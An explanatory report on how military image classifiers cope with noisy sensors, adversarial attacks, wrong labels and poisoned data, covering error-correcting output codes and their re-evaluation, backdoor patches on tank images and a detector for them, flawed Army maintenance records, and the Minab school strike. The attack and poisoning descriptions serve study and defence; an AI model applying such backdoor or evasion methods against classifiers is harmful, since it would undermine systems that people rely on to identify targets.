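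If all eight outputs match the tank's codeword, its score is 8, every other score is 0, and the tank's probability is 1. If damage to the image flips the second output, the tank's score falls to 6 and four other classes rise to 2. The formula ignores negative scores, so the tank's probability is 6/(6 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 6/14, or about 0.43. The answer is still correct because the tank has the highest probability, and the low value could warn an operator that something is wrong. If the second output were undecided, at 0, the tank's probability would be 7/11, or about 0.64.

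If the third output also flips, the tank, the truck and the missile launcher all score 4 and tie at one third each. A distance of 4 is enough to correct one error but not two.

The first column is 1 in every codeword, so it can't tell the classes apart. If that output alone flips, the tank still has a probability of 1, because all the other scores become negative. Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues delete this column when they use Hadamard codes in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (2026).

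Error correction works best when the outputs fail independently. In a single network, all outputs depend on the same internal features, so a disturbance that flips one often flips several. Verma and Swami therefore divided the outputs among an ensemble of separate networks. For a 16-bit code, they used four networks with four outputs each.

The method's developers acknowledged in a footnote that coding theory deals with random noise, whereas an attacker chooses each change. A code can guarantee the right answer if only a few bits flip, but a small change to an image could flip many.

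### What Verma and Swami reported

Verma and Swami tested the method on CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs described earlier, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared it with ordinary classifiers and with a model that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had produced by adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

The attacks were "white-box", meaning the attacker knew everything about the model. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the standard attack, projected gradient descent, which could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. For the noise test, Verma and Swami changed every pixel at random by up to 10% of the range.

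| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.8 | 86.4% | 7.0% | 81.5% |
| One-hot labels, new decoding, one network | 0.8 | 86.5% | 6.0% | 83.9% |
| 16-bit code, one network | 0.8 | 86.6% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| One-hot labels, new decoding, separate networks | 1.2 | 87.7% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| 16-bit code, separate networks | 2.3 | 88.8% | 51.5% | 84.2% |
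| 32-bit code, separate networks | 2.6 | 89.1% | 57.4% | 86.9% |
| 64-bit code, separate networks | 3.3 | 89.6% | 60.1% | 87.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 45.9 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 85.6% |

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size. The "new decoding" applied to one-hot labels is a version of the formula above with outputs between 0 and 1.

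Under attack, neither the code nor the separate networks alone raised accuracy above 10%, but together they raised it to more than 50%. The coded ensembles had not trained on any attacks, yet they were more accurate than the adversarially trained model both under attack and on clean images. On MNIST, the 16-bit ensemble scored 92.9% under the standard attack, about the same as the adversarially trained model's 92.5%.

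Verma and Swami also tested the CIFAR-10 models on images of random pixels, which have no right answer. The ordinary classifier answered with at least 90% confidence on about 60% of them, while the 64-bit ensemble almost never did. The adversarially trained model did so on only about 2%, so this advantage was not unique to the codes. Verma and Swami noted that they had not studied calibration carefully.

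### Checking the press release against the tables

In the Army Research Laboratory's press release, Swami said the team had reduced model complexity "by about a factor of 10" without affecting performance under normal conditions. That is fair if the comparison is with the adversarially trained model, which had 14 to 20 times as many parameters as the coded ensembles on CIFAR-10 and about eight times as many on MNIST. Compared with an ordinary classifier, however, the coded ensembles were three to four times larger on CIFAR-10 and slightly larger on MNIST.

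Swami also said that the model performed "two to eight times better" under attack, but the press release did not name the model it was compared with. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit ensemble's accuracy under the standard attack was 8.2 times that of the ordinary classifier but only 1.2 times that of the adversarially trained one. Other attacks gave ratios outside Swami's range. Under one, the 32-bit ensemble scored 77% and the ordinary classifier 4%, a factor of 19.

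The tenfold reduction in size is therefore true only in comparison with the adversarially trained model, and an eightfold gain in robustness under the standard attack is true only in comparison with the ordinary classifier. Anyone who read the two claims together could have wrongly concluded that the method was both ten times smaller and up to eight times more robust than the same model.

The laboratory suggested that the method's small size would suit military equipment with limited space, weight and power. It mentioned combat vehicles that classify images from their sensors, and tactical networks that monitor themselves. None of the reported experiments used military data.

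### The February 2020 re-evaluation

About a month after the press release, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The Army method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%, with the same limit on pixel changes. The ordinary classifier had scored 7.0% in the original, weaker test, so there was no longer any evidence that the codes protected against attack. Mądry, whose model had been the main rival in the original tests, was on the team, but two other groups later reached similar conclusions in their own experiments.

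The original test had misled Verma and Swami because of a numerical fault. A white-box attack chooses its changes to an image by following the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error. The Army model's code passed its outputs through several functions in a row, including logarithms, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, this made the calculated gradient unreliable. For example, in common 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1 and its calculated slope is 0, which gives an attack program no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the standard attack could not find them.

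The original paper's graph of accuracy against the size of the permitted change contained a warning sign. On MNIST, a change of half the brightness range can turn every image the same plain grey. No classifier can recognise a digit in a grey square, so a successful attack should have reduced accuracy to 10% or less. The graph showed nearly 40%, so the attack had failed to find a solution that was known to exist.

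Verma and Swami had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same graph. Accuracy fell steeply as the permitted change grew, which they took as evidence that gradient masking was not responsible. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that accuracy should have fallen much further.

The three NeurIPS reviewers did not catch the problem, and none of their reviews mentions numerical precision. Two of them asked about CIFAR-10, and one of those two also asked for stronger attacks. Verma and Swami added both, and the two reviewers raised their scores. The additional attacks gave similarly good results, probably because they relied on the same faulty slope.

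Tramèr and colleagues found that almost all thirteen defences had already faced attacks described as adapted to them. In their view, nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence has its own weak points and the tester has to understand how it works. A military buyer should therefore not rely only on a high score against a standard set of attacks, but also get a result from a skilled team that knew the defence in full and tried to defeat it.

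### Would a real opponent know the model?

These tests assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the classifier, which an enemy will rarely have. Secrecy is still not a dependable defence, because an opponent may recover a crashed drone, or train a substitute model and use it to prepare deceptive inputs. Gradient masking offers little protection against a substitute, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients, which are not masked.

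*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences, including the Army method, against attackers who could not see inside the model. Some of these attackers could send the model images and observe its answers, and had some or all of its training data. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy on attacked images by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. This result is for the group, so it is only indirect evidence about the Army method.

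### Wrong answers with high confidence

Verma and Swami also argued that even when an attack succeeded, a model using their method would often give the wrong answer a low probability, as in the example with the flipped bit. An operator could then reject that answer.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) tested both arguments in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*. They built their own coded classifiers and set the attacker the harder task of making the model give one particular wrong answer. They attacked 300 images from each of three collections and, with their strongest settings, succeeded on 98.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, 93.3% of the traffic signs and 72.3% of the handwritten digits. On the first two collections, the typical change to a pixel was only about 3 levels on a scale of 255. The traffic-sign model used 32-bit codes, so a longer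 code did not prevent the attack.

Low confidence did not reliably reveal attacks either. On CIFAR-10, the model's average confidence in its answers was 0.91 for clean images. After a basic attack, its average confidence in the attacker's chosen answer was 0.55, which an operator might have noticed. When Zhang and colleagues made high confidence part of the attacker's goal, that average rose to 0.99, while the attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%.

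### Attempts to repair the method

Tramèr and colleagues did not rule out that some version of these defences could work, and several groups have since tried to improve output codes. In the Army's 16-bit ensemble, each group of four outputs shared a network. Philippon and Gagné suspected that this was too much sharing. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), they compared that arrangement with versions that shared less, and tested them with attacks based on those of Tramèr and colleagues.

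| 16-bit code on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack with a 3% pixel limit |
|---|---|---|
| Four outputs share most layers | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Two outputs share most layers | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Sixteen independent networks | 85.8% | 26.4% |

An ordinary ensemble of sixteen networks scored close to zero, so the codes seem to help when the networks are fully independent. Philippon and Gagné also repeated the check that had exposed the original result. As they allowed larger pixel changes, accuracy fell to about zero, as it should. Longer codes did not help further. The 64-bit version with independent networks scored 23.6%, perhaps because its outputs had learned more similar tasks.

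The repaired method is still wrong on almost three quarters of attacked images, and it has to run sixteen complete networks for every input. Adversarially training each network raised accuracy under attack to 41.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 80.7%. Philippon and Gagné did not include an adversarially trained ordinary network in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 41.6% came from the codes.

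Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, let the model learn its own codewords. Their best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard attack was 14.5%, compared with 0% for an ordinary model. On traffic signs, the same version reached 13.0% under attack, but it would be of little use even in good conditions, because its clean accuracy was only 57.9%, compared with 92.0% for the ordinary model.

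### The smaller claim about random noise

The re-evaluations by Tramèr and Zhang concerned deliberate attacks, so they do not affect the random-noise results. Gradient masking can't have inflated those results, because adding random noise to an image does not use the model's gradient.

The gain was modest, however. Under random noise, the 64-bit ensemble scored 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary classifier 81.5%. The ensemble was already 3.2 points better on clean images, so only 2.8 points of the 6.0-point difference came from losing less accuracy to the noise. The ensemble was also about four times larger. The adversarially trained model lost only 1.5 points to the noise, compared with 2.1 for the 64-bit ensemble.

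It is also unclear whether the codes caused the gain. Under noise, one-hot labels with the new decoding formula and separate networks scored 85.2%, compared with 84.2% for the 16-bit code with separate networks. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the decoding and from using several networks. On MNIST, with much stronger noise, the 32-bit ensemble scored 85.8% and the ordinary classifier 78.5%. Changing only the decoding formula raised the score to 82.9%, which is more than half of that gain.

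Kumoi and colleagues have since worked out when longer codes should help. Suppose that two codewords differ in $d$ bits. Each of those bits contributes an average amount of evidence $m$ for the right class, plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The evidence adds up to $dm$, but the errors partly cancel, so their total is only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The chance that the wrong class of the two wins is then

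$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{m\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. If $m$ is half of $\sigma$, the chance of error is 15.9% at a distance of 4 and 2.3% at a distance of 16. Kumoi and colleagues proved that, for independent errors of this kind, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier shrinks exponentially as the distance grows.

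They also proved that this benefit has a limit when the errors are not independent. If a disturbance affects the evidence for a whole class, it pushes many outputs in the same wrong direction, and no choice of codewords can remove the extra error. In one of their examples, lengthening the code stopped helping once the code was equivalent to about 10 independent bits.

The theory deals with noise in the classifiers' outputs, but dirty data from military sensors damages the input, and every network in the ensemble receives the same damaged image. If smoke hides a tank's turret, many outputs may shift towards "truck" together, and a longer code will correct little of that error. Random pixel noise is probably an easier case, since different networks may react to it differently. Verma and Swami's tables include no tests with blur, occlusion, compression or missing data.

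The Army researchers also did not compare the codes with noise augmentation, which is simpler. The German Aerospace Center reported much larger gains from augmentation on CIFAR-10, but its tests used different and stronger noise, so the results are not directly comparable. Even so, a developer who expects a noisy sensor would have good reason to try augmentation first. The two methods could also be combined, because augmentation changes the images and the codes change the labels.

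It is also unclear how well the method works on larger images. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, while the MSTAR radar images used in the studies above have up to 16 times as many. Verma and Swami warned that in larger images, small changes might overcome even well-separated codewords, and suggested that longer codes might help. The later results with 32-bit and 64-bit codes give little support to the idea that longer codes help against deliberate attacks.

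### What became of the method

The Army has not publicly announced any vehicle, weapon or network that uses these output codes. Researchers still study the codes, partly to handle a different kind of fault. *Error Correction Output Codes for Robust Neural Networks against Weight-errors* (by Yu, Jing and colleagues) and *HiER-BLS* (2026) use them to protect classifiers against errors in a model's own stored numbers, which could matter for military computers with unreliable memory. This work does not renew support for the claim about deceptive inputs.

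Swami has described a wider problem than his method addressed. In AFCEA's *Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning*, an interview with two of the laboratory's scientists, he said that an opponent could corrupt the training data, the model or the operational data. He added that the Army does not control all its data sources and has to ask how far it can trust the labels that come with them. Codewords don't protect against wrong labels, because a network trained on a wrong label will learn the wrong codeword.

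## What happens when the labels or stored records are wrong?

Label noise means wrong class labels in the training data. It can make a classifier unreliable even when every sensor works perfectly, because training teaches the model to repeat analysts' mistakes. Noise augmentation and occlusion training don't help, since both assume the label is right. A system that relies on stored records, such as maintenance logs and target lists, will act on false information if those records are wrong, however well it recognises images.

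### How wrong labels arise

Analysts often can't check the label they give to a radar image. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many targets are "non-cooperative", meaning they send no identifying signal. At sea, echoes from the waves, known as clutter, can hide a target. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that even experts struggle to label such data consistently.

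The pattern of labeling errors matters as well as their number. Some errors are random, equally likely for every image and every wrong class. Others depend on the image, because analysts mislabel faint targets more often than clear ones. Others depend on the class. In an example from Zang and colleagues, analysts may label small vessels as buoys but would rarely make that mistake with large ones.

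Fu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on MSTAR, the radar collection of ten military vehicles. They changed some of the training labels, then scored the classifiers on separate test images. In one set of tests, they replaced each changed label with a random choice from the other nine vehicles. In the other, they replaced it with a similar vehicle, such as labeling a T-72 tank as a T-62.

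| Wrong training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Fu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 86.4% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 40%, random | 77.9% | 89.4% | 98.1% |
| 60%, random | 54.9% | 81.5% | 95.5% |
| 80%, random | 29.1% | 49.9% | 80.2% |
| 20%, similar vehicle | 94.5% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| 40%, similar vehicle | 76.9% | 72.1% | 90.7% |
| 50%, similar vehicle | 71.5% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

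A model can still learn when 80% of its labels are wrong if the errors are random, because they spread over nine classes. Each wrong label then appears on only about 9% of a vehicle's images, while the right one appears on 20%. Confusion between two similar vehicles is harder to overcome, because a vehicle's mislabeled images all get the same wrong label. Co-teaching, an older method for handling wrong labels, did worse than ordinary training in those tests.

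### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Neural networks usually learn the consistent patterns in their data first and memorise the exceptions later, so an image with a wrong label tends to have a high loss early in training. Developers can use that loss to find suspect examples and reduce their influence.

Fu and colleagues begin with five passes through the training data. They then fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses in each class, one for low losses and one for high. The position of an image's loss on these curves gives the probability $\pi$ that its label is correct. Each class needs its own curves because some vehicles are harder to recognise, and a single cut-off would treat many of their correct labels as errors.

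If $\pi$ is at least 0.6, the method keeps the label $y$ but blends it with the model's own average prediction $\hat{y}$ for slightly altered copies of the image:

$$\bar{y}=\pi\,y+(1-\pi)\,\hat{y}$$

Suppose an analyst labelled an image "T-72", $\pi$ is 0.7, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to T-72 and 0.8 to T-62. The blended label is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 for T-72 and 0.24 for T-62. A later step raises the larger value and lowers the smaller one. If $\pi$ is below 0.6, the method replaces the analyst's label with a prediction.

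A correctly labelled example may also have a high loss if it is unusual, such as a tank with uncommon equipment. The method could therefore discard the rare examples that an army most needs its classifier to learn.

### Comparing two views of the same target

A single network that corrects its own labels can reinforce its own mistakes. Co-teaching reduces this risk by training two networks from different starting points. Each network selects the examples on which it has the lowest losses, and the other network trains on them. The two make different errors at first, so one can filter out wrong labels that the other would have memorised. Zang and colleagues note that training a second network takes more computation, and that the networks gradually become alike, which makes them less able to filter out each other's errors.

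Fu and colleagues also train two networks that check each other, but they give each network a list of 40 scattering centres as well as the radar image. Scattering centres are the points on the vehicle that return the strongest echoes, and the list records their positions, strengths and other physical properties. These properties change less than the image does when the viewing angle changes.

Adding scattering centres does not help every method. When 40% of the labels were randomly wrong, it reduced the accuracy of one rival method, UNICON, from 94.4% to 81.8% and slightly raised that of another, DivideMix, from 94.0% to 94.6%.

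Wrong labels also make distribution shift more harmful. In a separate test with four vehicle types and 30% random label errors, Fu and colleagues used versions of the BMP-2 and T-72 that were missing from the training data. Ordinary training scored 58.2%, DivideMix 59.2% and the new method 81.6%. DivideMix had scored between 94% and 97% with similar error rates on familiar versions of all ten vehicles. A method that handles wrong labels well in a standard test may therefore be of little use when a vehicle differs from the versions in the training data.

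The image and the scattering centres come from the same radar recording. If a decoy imitates a tank's echoes well enough to fool the analyst, both may support the wrong label.

### A loss function that tolerates errors

Zang and colleagues leave the labels alone and change the loss function. Suppose an analyst has labelled a boat as a buoy, and the model gives "buoy" a probability of only 1%. Raising it to 2% lowers the usual logarithmic loss by 0.69. For a correctly labelled image, raising the probability from 90% to 91% lowers the loss by only 0.011. Training therefore puts far more effort into fitting the wrong label. Zang and colleagues use a simpler loss, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class:

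$$\ell = 1-p$$

Each of those one-point increases now lowers the loss by the same amount, 0.01, so the wrong label no longer dominates.

For random errors, they also proved how far this loss can be trusted. Let $K$ be the number of classes, $\varphi$ the share of wrong labels, and $R$ the average loss that a model would have if all labels were correct. Its average loss on the mislabelled data is then

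$$\hat{R}=\varphi+\left(1-\frac{K\varphi}{K-1}\right)R$$

With two classes and 30% wrong labels, this becomes $\hat{R}=0.3+0.4R$. A good model with $R=0.05$ scores 0.32 and a worse one with $R=0.20$ scores 0.38. Both losses look bad, but the better model still has the lower one, so training still favours it. At 50% wrong labels, both models score 0.5 and training can't tell them apart. Above 50%, the worse model has the lower loss. The general limit is

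$$\varphi<\frac{K-1}{K}$$

which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

Zang and colleagues tested the loss on two public sets of real radar recordings, one of a steel buoy about three nautical miles from a radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast, and the other of six types of drone. They added errors to the training labels and tested on correct ones. For the buoy, they measured detection probability at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. Their graphs show that it stayed fairly stable as the share of randomly wrong labels rose, then fell abruptly near 50%, as the formula predicts. The new loss did better than co-teaching and the usual loss, and it tolerated more errors when there were more classes of drone.

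The 90% limit for ten classes assumes that errors spread evenly over all the wrong classes. When errors depend on the true class, the right label must be more common than any single wrong one. If analysts confuse the T-72 only with the T-62, the limit drops back to 50%, even with ten classes.

For errors that depend on the image or the class, the proof also requires a model that could classify correctly labelled data perfectly. Zang and colleagues think deep networks can easily meet this condition. That is doubtful for faint targets in rough seas, where the echo may not contain enough information for any model to classify it perfectly, and where analysts are also most likely to make mistakes. In the paper's tests, the method became less robust as the sea got rougher.

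A developer also needs to estimate the error rate, which the formula does not provide. One way is to have several experts independently relabel a random sample.

### Deliberately poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an opponent tampers with the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. The opponent may change labels, alter images subtly while leaving their labels correct, or do both. In a backdoor attack, the tampering teaches the model to associate a visible mark with a chosen class. The model classifies images normally unless they contain the mark, for example on the side of a tank.

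The TNO study *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025) warns that relying on public datasets and pretrained models exposes militaries to corrupted training data, because nobody inspects every image in a large public collection.

The TNO team tested a backdoor attack on 1,456 images of military tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack produced the intended wrong answer on at most 10% of marked test images. In the most successful version, with 40% poisoned, this rose to 52%. But the detector's F1 score on clean images, which reflects both missed objects and false reports, fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that ordinary testing would probably reveal.

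The detector also mistook unmarked vehicles for the attacker's chosen class, often at a similar rate. Much of the damage therefore came from the wrong labels rather than the mark, which makes a poorly made backdoor hard to distinguish from careless labelling.

Liezenga and colleagues then built a tool to find the marked images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds an artificial patch badly. The tool finds the worst-rebuilt area of each image and flags the image if the error there is unusually large. The autoencoder can be trained on civilian images, so a defender does not need a large set of military images known to be clean.

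On the military images, the tool had an AUROC of 0.941. AUROC is the probability that the tool scores a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best existing method scored 0.902 and another scored 0.538. But half of the test images were poisoned. In a real collection with far fewer poisoned images, a larger share of the flagged images would be false alarms. The tool also detects only visible patches, so it would miss an attack that changed only the labels.

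### Maintenance records

Armies also want to train models on their own paperwork, for example to predict when vehicles will break down. In *Dirty Data* by Callahan, Canchola and colleagues (2026), six US Army captains examined the records such models would use. In a typical month, more than half of the entries for maintenance work recorded a time of 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes). Most entries were under an hour even for tasks that should take several hours according to Army manuals.

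The captains blame incentives. Soldiers must type in a figure by hand to satisfy a reporting rule, and they gain nothing from making it accurate. Monthly totals can still look reasonable because a few very large entries offset the many tiny ones.

They also analysed odometer readings from 4,097 Caterpillar D7 bulldozers, but their article gives inconsistent figures. They first write that more than 82% of 196,516 readings were "useless" and that about 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as an odometer that ran backwards. Later, they apply the 82% figure to the records with anomalous mileage histories. The first version is probably right, because the captains also write that nearly two-thirds of the vehicles had impossible values. If so, fewer than 36,000 usable readings remain, or about nine per bulldozer.

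A second Army article, *Show Me the Data!* (Reed, 2026), found that 10,627 of 14,123 maintenance personnel (75%) had entered their timesheets improperly in November 2025. In April 2026 the Army dropped its requirement to track how maintenance workers spend their hours. The change removes a reason to invent figures but may also leave fewer records.

The label-noise methods would not work on this data, because they depend on correct labels outnumbering each kind of wrong one, and soldiers may log a three-hour repair as 0.1 hours more often than as three. The expected repair times in the manuals are a better check because they don't depend on what soldiers type. The captains' preferred remedy is to make accurate entries useful to the people who enter them. They give the example of an experimental aviation platform that lets mechanics track their own training and fills in routine fields automatically.

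### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reported that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have.

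Public evidence showed that the building was a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

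A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. As of September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their internal report until after the November elections at the earliest, sources told Bloomberg (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times).

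The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from anonymous officials. Many news articles repeat the same Bloomberg interviews, so they add little independent confirmation.

WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said in March that US Central Command carried out the strike using coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials later told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and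 depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

Targeting officials also reportedly used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which was even older but showed a playground. The age of the images may therefore not be the whole explanation.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

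### What is known about AI's part

According to Air Force Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame. They pointed to stale data that people had compiled and fed into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, which combines many sources of intelligence.

The officials who later described the Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg gave AI a larger but indirect role, saying that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. The two accounts are compatible, since people created the outdated record and misplaced trust in the software may have been one reason nobody corrected it. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before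 strike* likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

The Pentagon has not disclosed whether any AI model proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or only displayed an entry that people had already approved. Published descriptions of the software differ. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model from Anthropic that works inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither description shows what role the software played in the case of the school. It is also unclear whether commanders ordered target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target.

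### Why a better classifier would not correct the record

Training for noisy sensors would probably not have helped at Minab, because nothing reported about the strike suggests that noise, fog or blur caused the error. A classifier could label a sharp but outdated image correctly and still be wrong about what is at the site now. If planners take the target's identity and coordinates from a database, the classifier might never be run on an image of the site. Even with a new image, a model trained to recognize military vehicles would have no class for a school.

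Correcting the record requires information from outside it. The simplest check is the date someone last verified the target. The reported warnings used this date, but staff could ignore them. A stricter system would block a target with an old verification date until a named person had checked it again. Linking the databases would have put the analyst's 2019 note beside the target entry. Software could also compare old and new satellite images and flag the target for review when walls or entrances appear, without needing to identify what the building is for.

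Some targeting experts want software to compare military targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person, The Decoder reports. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many errors they miss.

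These checks are much more useful if they draw on different sources. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and each of two checks misses a fifth of them. If the checks fail independently, fewer than one outdated record gets past both on average. If the second check reads the same database as the first and repeats its mistakes, four get through.

People also need time to act on the warnings. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and officials said the pace had shortened the time for finalising targets. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 sound targets in the example, staff would have to investigate 49 false alarms as well as the real errors. The Pentagon had cut staff from the teams that assessed the risk to civilians before a strike, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

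## Can a system tell when a sensor is unreliable and compensate?

A system can often detect a sensor fault that its developers simulated in training, and a second sensor can then make up for some of the loss. Systems are much worse at recognising inputs unlike anything in their training data, and may be more confident on those than on familiar ones. A second sensor helps less if the same fog or jamming affects both.

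### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If fog hides everything but a vehicle's outline, the image may fit a tank and a truck equally well. More training won't resolve that ambiguity, so the system needs another sensor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as what a new type of vehicle looks like, and can arise even when the image is sharp. Training on more images of that vehicle would reduce the uncertainty, or a person who recognises the vehicle could identify it.

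Developers can separate the two by comparing the answers of an ensemble of networks trained from different starting points. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how two very different situations can produce the same average. Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that an image shows a tank:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank or truck in fog | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
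| Unfamiliar vehicle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In fog, every network is unsure, which indicates aleatoric uncertainty. With the unfamiliar vehicle, every network is sure but they disagree, which indicates epistemic uncertainty. A quantity called mutual information measures the disagreement:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is network $m$'s answer, $\bar p$ is the average of all $M$ answers, and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50/50 answer and 0 for a completely certain one. The mutual information is 0 in fog and 1 bit for the unfamiliar vehicle.

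*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) applies this measure to a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of plausible values for each internal number, so repeated runs give different answers. It treats high mutual information on an MSTAR radar image as a sign of an adversarial input. If the networks in an ensemble learned from the same data, however, they have the same gaps and may all give the same wrong answer.

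### What a softmax score leaves out

Most classifiers report a single softmax probability, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. This probability depends only on the differences between the raw scores (logits), not on their size. Logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the first class a probability of 99.99%, and so do logits of 5, −5 and −5. The lower scores may mean that the image closely resembles nothing in the training data, but softmax discards that information.

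Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, give an example from a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A network gave its top answer a probability of 1.0 on one image and 0.998 on another. The first answer was right, but on the second image the true class ranked only 27th. Another measure, the negative free energy, separated the two images clearly, at 32.5 and 14.1. It uses the size of the logits $z_k$:

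$$-F(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For the two sets of logits above, the measure is about 12 and 5. The two photographs were chosen as an illustration, but the measure also tended to fall across the whole test set as images became harder.

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$. With two classes and $T=2.5$, a confidence of 99.3% falls to 88%. The developer picks the $T$ that makes confidence match accuracy on data withheld from training. This corrects average overconfidence on similar data, but the same $T$ applies to every input, so it can't lower confidence only for an unfamiliar vehicle. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that calibration is a particular problem for radar images when the training set is small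 or differs from the test set.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list, such as "T-72 or T-62", that contains the right class at a chosen rate. This guarantee holds only on average across all inputs, and only if new data resemble the data used to set up the method. Higher guaranteed rates require longer lists. On the 100-class photographs, one standard method's lists averaged 3.2 classes for a 90% guarantee and 25.8 for 99%. Akhavan Attar and colleagues reduced the 99% average to 22.9 by using the free energy.

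### Detecting unfamiliar ships

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested whether such scores reveal a type of target that is missing from the training data. They used two public collections of satellite radar images with three types of ship. FUSARShip has a resolution of about 1.5 metres and OpenSARShip about 20 metres. In each test, they trained classifiers on two types and checked whether three scores could pick out the third:

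- **Softmax** flags answers with a low top probability.
- **Dropout** runs the model ten times with random parts switched off, and flags answers that vary.
- **Distance** converts the image into a list of numbers and flags it if it is far from the average of every known type.

The table gives each score's AUROC as a percentage, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Unseen type | Collection | Softmax | Dropout | Distance |
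|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 62.9% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
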